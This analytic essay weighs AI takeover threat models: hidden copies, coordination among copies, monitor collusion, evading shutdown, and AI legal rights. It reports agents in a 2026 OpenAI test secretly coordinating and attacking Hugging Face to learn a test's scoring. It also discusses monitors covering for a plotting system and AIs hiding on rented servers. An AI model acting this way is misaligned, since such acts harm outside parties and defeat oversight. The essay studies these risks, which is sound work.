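A very large population of copies would be hard to hide. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and uses a kilowatt of electricity, including cooling. Running 320 million of Karnofsky's copies would take 32 million chips and 32 gigawatts, about the output of 30 large nuclear reactors. Ten thousand copies would need only one megawatt, about as much as a medium-sized office complex might use.

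The number of copies of an AI system matters most when they can all act at once. Under Lanchester's square law, a large force of ordinary soldiers can beat a smaller, better one, but extra copies add little when they have to take turns using one laboratory or robot.

### Whether the copies act as one side

A few developers could end up running nearly all the most capable AI systems. In an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies, each with one to three top models running as a million copies. He says about ten minds would then decide almost everything.

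Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. The plot described earlier needed the support of 20 commanders, who decided independently and were each 80 per cent likely to go along with it, so the chance that all of them would was about 1 per cent. If the commanders were replaced by 20 copies that always decide alike, the chance would be 80 per cent.

Copies of an AI system that do different jobs are in different situations. One copy may negotiate for a buyer and another for the seller, with different instructions and information. To cooperate, they would need a way to communicate and a common aim that outweighs those instructions.

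METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a case in which copies cooperated without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data.

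The agents divided the work among themselves. Shivam reports that one agent gave out about 10 per cent of all assignments during its active periods, and that others passed on parts of their assignments. In a sample of 30 agents, nine were doing work that this agent had assigned directly or indirectly. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that some agents gave up their own attempts at the test to get information for the others.

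Clark (2026) concludes in *Import AI 471* that AI systems may be better at coordinating than people, and much faster. The incident is good evidence that large numbers of copies can organise themselves, even when the people in charge meant to keep them apart. It is weaker evidence that they organise themselves better than people do, because there was no comparison group of 1,200 human hackers with the same opportunity.

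The agents also had unusually good reasons to cooperate. They all faced the same kind of test, and one agent's discovery could help the others pass. Greenblatt reports that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. Copies working for rival companies would have much less to gain from helping one another.

About 500 of the 1,200 agents took no part in the attack, though some of them may never have had the chance. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes one agent that refused because it considered the activity malicious. But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity, so the cooperation was not strictly limited to copies of a single model.

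The agents didn't gain lasting power from any of this. They were trying to pass a test, and they depended on OpenAI's computers. The investigators studied a single week and did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

### Whether their interests conflict with ours

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that AI systems want to overthrow humanity and leaves the reasons for later essays. Barak and Edelman think this is the assumption that needs defending. In their view, there is no reason to expect a model trained on short tasks to develop a long-term goal such as taking over the world.

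OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of a text. If GPT-3 were optimizing its total score over a long passage of its own, it could write "blah" again and again. The first few repetitions would score poorly, but after about ten the next word would be easy to predict. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

Developers now reward models for completing much longer tasks, so the example applies less well to current systems. Barak and Edelman also accept that training in short episodes could produce long-term goals by accident, though they think preventing this would be easier than giving an AI the right long-term goals.

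A short-term goal can be enough to cause a conflict. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to do well on a test, and this brought them into conflict with a company that had nothing to do with it. But a short-term goal also limits the conflict, because an agent whose only goal is to pass a test has no use for power after the test is over. An agent whose goal is to maximise something forever can always use more power.

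### People with AI of their own

Unlike chimpanzees, who had no humans working for them, people will have AI systems on their side. Barak and Edelman therefore compare AI systems that pursue long-term goals with people who use AI for short-term work. They imagine a company run entirely by AI competing against one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and they don't expect the all-AI company to have a large advantage.

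Part of their reasoning is that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Physicists took centuries to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can learn it. A person might likewise use an AI's best ideas without being able to think of them, provided the AI can explain why they work.

Chess is a less comforting precedent, which Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person and an engine playing together could consistently beat an engine alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared and engines became much stronger, presumably because the human no longer added anything. But the human in such a team still chose which side the engine played for, and that choice matters far more in politics than in chess.

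Waiting for human decisions also takes time. If a person needs an hour to approve each response, an opponent that works at 50 times human speed can do more than a week's work between responses. People could let their own AI systems respond without approval, but they would then rely on those systems' loyalty.

Many governments and companies will have AI, and they may be able to keep any single system in check. Cold Takes argues that this balance of power doesn't protect people if the AI systems on every side cooperate with one another. The outcome then depends on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans.

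Long AI takeover plots are vulnerable for the same reason that long tasks are, because a small chance of failure at each step accumulates, but this protects people only if the AI monitors don't cover for the plotting system. Suppose a takeover requires 100 steps, and people find out about it if a monitor reports any one of them. If monitors independently report 2 per cent of steps, the plot stays secret 13 per cent of the time. If the monitors are copies of the plotting system and cover for it, so that they report only 0.1 per cent of steps, the plot stays secret 90 per cent of the time.

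People can also switch off the computers. Karnofsky thinks AI systems could prevent this by recruiting human allies to rent servers for them, or by secretly using a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work. He admits his examples are speculative. Ten thousand hidden copies are much easier to imagine than 320 million, so people who discovered the copies early would still have most of the computing power and most of the AI systems that run on it.

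### Legal rights and trade

Even if AI systems and people want different things, both might do better by trading than by fighting. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that current law discourages such trade. An AI can't own anything or enforce a promise, and people can switch it off or retrain it whenever they like. It therefore has little to lose by attacking, and people who expect an attack have reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does.

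"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving suitable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Humans and AI systems could then each expect to gain from trade year after year, and either side would lose those gains by starting a conflict. A ban on mistreating AI systems would not have the same effect, because people would get nothing in return and so would have little reason to obey it.

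Suppose that each year peace has a 90 per cent chance of lasting another year, so an AI would receive ten years of income on average, including the present year. A successful attack would be worth 200 to the AI, and a failed attack would be worth nothing.

| AI's yearly income from trade | Expected income from peace | Chance of victory that makes an attack worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | above 5% |
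| 5 | 50 | above 25% |
| 10 | 100 | above 50% |
| 20 | 200 | never |

An AI that earns almost nothing might attack even if it will probably lose. If it had an income of 10 and victory were worth 200, it would attack only with a better than even chance of winning. Rights could therefore prevent reckless attacks by fairly weak systems, but they do less to restrain a system that is nearly certain to win. If victory were worth 1,000, the same AI with an income of 10 would attack with any chance above 10 per cent.

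An AI might also use its income from trade to fund a later conflict. If it can own property, it can save that income and buy more computers. If its chance of victory rises from 30 to 60 per cent while it saves, an AI with an income of 10 will keep the peace at first and attack later. States face the same problem of relative gains, but it is harder here because one of the parties can copy itself.

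People may also become less useful as trading partners. If AI systems can do almost everything cheaply, the gain from comparative advantage could be tiny, and the systems might then earn more by taking the land and electricity that people use than by trading with them.

AI systems would also have to trust the arrangement, even though a legislature that grants rights can repeal them and the courts would be run by the AIs' trading partners. If an AI makes a million copies of itself and one breaks a contract, a court would have to decide whether the others owe compensation. Rights could also make people less safe if a developer needed a court's permission to switch off a system that was behaving dangerously.

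Salib and Goldstein's proposal is most promising if governments adopt it while people are still strong enough to defend themselves and AI systems still need what people can offer. Karnofsky also thinks AI systems might deserve rights and would welcome a compromise that respected them. But he doesn't expect a compromise from AI systems that could defeat humanity, because they could run the world according to their own goals.
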